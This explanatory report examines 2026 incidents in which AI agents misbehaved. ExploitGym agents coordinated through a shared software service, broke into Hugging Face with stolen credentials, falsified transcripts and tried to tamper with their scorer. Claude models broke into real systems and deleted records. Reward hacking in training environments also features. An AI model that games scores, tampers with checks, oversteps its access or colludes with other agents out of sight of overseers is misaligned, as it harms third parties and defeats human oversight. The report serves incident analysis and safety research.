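In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. In each task, the agent must use a specified vulnerability in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the specified vulnerability doesn't give access to the flag.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 agents, many stuck on impossible tasks, discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared service for installing software, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report these findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR.

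Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking the program. This was specification gaming, and submitting the calculated flags would have earned full marks. But the agents had read the paper describing the benchmark and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI had not implemented.

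The agents targeted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for clues about the scorer. They found users' credentials on the open internet and broke into the company's systems on July 11. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of computers. They went from controlling one worker to having high-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

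OpenAI first said, on July 21, that the models had been seeking the test solutions. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* describes how this explanation changed in August. Wijk and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not check these labels in detail, and the two motives overlap because records of earlier attempts could also reveal how the scorer worked.

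The revised explanation is more plausible because the agents could already calculate the answers and were looking for a way to make the scorer accept them. Believing that the check was stricter had moved them from gaming towards tampering, much as a stricter prompt in Kouremetis's tests shifted cheating towards the test infrastructure. Closing one loophole may therefore reduce the hack rate but make the remaining exploits more severe.

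### Who joined and what stopped them

About 700 of the 1,200 agents (58%) joined the attack. Of the 533 that had a clear opportunity, having been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined, although some did so only briefly. At most about 50 of the 500 non-joiners came from this group. Wijk and colleagues don't explain why the others stayed out, but many may have finished before the attack or arrived as it was ending. They describe one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and refused outright.

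Many other agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely changed what they did. One avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. A third reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

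Some agents sacrificed their own chance of passing by ending or breaking their runs to gather information for the others. An agent interested only in its own score would have little reason to do this, but several of these agents thought they had already lost their chance because their transcripts showed the calculated flag. Training may also have contributed, since OpenAI says it trained the main model involved for persistence and for collaboration with other agents.

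The attack weakened sharply at about 01:30 on July 12, when a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the analysis identified as its leading coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended these runs, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13, and OpenAI didn't connect its models to the break-in until July 20. Since the agents apparently didn't stop of their own accord, the damage they did doesn't show how far they would have gone.

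OpenAI had missed an earlier chance to intervene. On June 27, a security alert led staff to agents that were using the same software service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network, but the on-call team advised that the evaluation could continue. After an outage in early July, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7. By the next day, agents had found a new route to the internet.

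If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of them. The hack rate could be higher, because Wijk and colleagues received transcripts only from agents that had used the message board, and other agents may have cheated alone. Similar behaviour also occurred outside hacking tasks. In May, during training, one agent tried to get around its internet restrictions to finish a spreadsheet, and another left a note asking other agents for a protein database file. The model that later led the attack trained while such notes and unintended internet access were available. If these workarounds ever earned reward, training would have made them more common.

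### Interference with the scoring process

The agents tried to tamper with their evaluation in three ways. First, they falsified the record of their own actions. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%, show a command or result that differs from what happened. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and no agent seems to have managed to rewrite earlier parts of its transcript.

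Second, agents tried to replace the programs they had to attack with easier ones. They placed an altered program where an evaluation could have loaded it, but OpenAI found no evidence that any evaluation did. Third, they studied the scorer by leaving scripts that would send back information after they submitted their work. One script revealed the beginning of the command that runs the scorer.

Satter and Seetharaman report that OpenAI said the tampering did not affect the records its automated systems reviewed. But attempts were common. The 7% is far above the 0.14% rate of tampering in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, although these agents worked for days, shared their methods and were selected because they used the message board. The case has no comparison model, so it can't show that gaming led to the tampering.

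On July 19, agents based on a different internal model got further into OpenAI's own systems. They used keys and code left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. According to OpenAI, they also obtained access tokens for the services that manage its secrets and cloud identities, and created network entry points that may have exposed a small part of its internal infrastructure to the internet. This access could let agents read grading code or change how an evaluation is scored.

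The July 19 agents also got part of their method from stored files. In the mathematical models of training, an exploit spreads only through reinforcement. In this incident, the exploit passed from one model to another without further training, so retraining the first model would not have removed it.

### Claude models on real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, across seven runs, in which Claude models broke into real systems. In each, the model had to find a flag in a fictional scenario and was told in its prompt that it had no internet access. A configuration error in the evaluations, which an outside partner had built, gave the models internet access.

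| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Repeatedly described them as simulated and continued |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company whose name matched the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
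| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | At first decided the internet was a replica, then stopped when it realised its mistake |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after it could not abort the task | Not yet assessed in depth |

These incidents were severe, but they are better described as overeager task completion than as exploitation of a score. One test is what work would have remained if nobody were scoring the task. The ExploitGym agents could already calculate their flags and spent much of their effort making the flags look legitimate. The Claude models were still looking for a flag, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, coordinate with other agents or pursue a goal beyond the exercise. The distinction isn't sharp, because finding the flag also earns the score.

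Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but very few of those transcripts gave a model the same opportunity. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A behaviour can be very rare across a developer's records and still be the usual response to a particular situation. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on real systems.

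Anthropic also restarted the models from points within the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking as the signs that the system was real became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model had stopped in the original run but continued in most of the reruns, so its original good behaviour may have been luck.

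Anthropic had seen milder forms of this behaviour before. In a business evaluation, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, although it had earlier called it unethical. Claude Mythos Preview used low-level access to running processes to search for user credentials. Anthropic considers the four incidents more severe than these cases, but not a new kind of failure.

### Flawed training environments

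Training may encourage models both to exploit scores and to be overeager in completing tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that tasks that allow cheating, or that a model can't solve without it, cause a disproportionate share of misaligned behaviour. In February, the company discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one and adding disclaimers to exploit a reward meant for honesty.

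Anthropic struggled to repair the environments because it was creating them faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and configuration errors. Some flaws remained because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and others remained because they were missed.

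Anthropic suspects that these flaws contributed to its incidents. Its best evidence is the model it deliberately trained in 80 vulnerable environments. That model attacked simulated infrastructure and was willing to tamper with its own reward, while Anthropic's production models did not misbehave to the same degree. This shows that such training can produce the behaviour, but not that it did so in the four incidents. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning about whether its environment was real. Similar reasoning appeared in training transcripts but did not become more common during training.

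### What case reports leave out

To calculate a hack rate, we need to know how many times an agent had the same opportunity and did not take it. Incident reports rarely include this number. For example, OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute found 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of a cybersecurity test. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two and another developer's models for 17. Without the number of runs for each model, these counts can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to break the rules than the other models.

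Severe incidents are also more likely to be investigated. A break-in at another company leads to an investigation, but an agent that reaches a dead end and admits it usually does not. Published cases therefore make a typical exploit look more harmful than it is. They may also make exploits look rarer than they are, since minor ones can go unnoticed.

Investigators also depend on the developer for data. OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine and had the right to redact non-public information. OpenAI selected their first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, and these contained only about 30% of the agents' attack-related activity. The investigators did not learn that agents had successfully falsified records until OpenAI gave them a much fuller set on their third visit.

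The full set of transcripts was too large for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents in the transcripts. The investigators found no case in which it lied to them, but they couldn't rule this out.

A model's reasoning can also mislead investigators. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models' reasoning included statements that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that it had relied too heavily on those statements. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's claim that the systems were simulated as true.

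People also judge severity differently, partly because they expect different things of future models. Platformer reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, felt the Hugging Face incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. This is her personal assessment of how close the agents' conduct came to a takeover, and the actual damage was far smaller than that comparison might suggest.

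According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Such logs would reduce the bias toward severe incidents. Calculating hack rates would also require counting the runs in which an agent had the same tools, faced the same obstacle and stopped.
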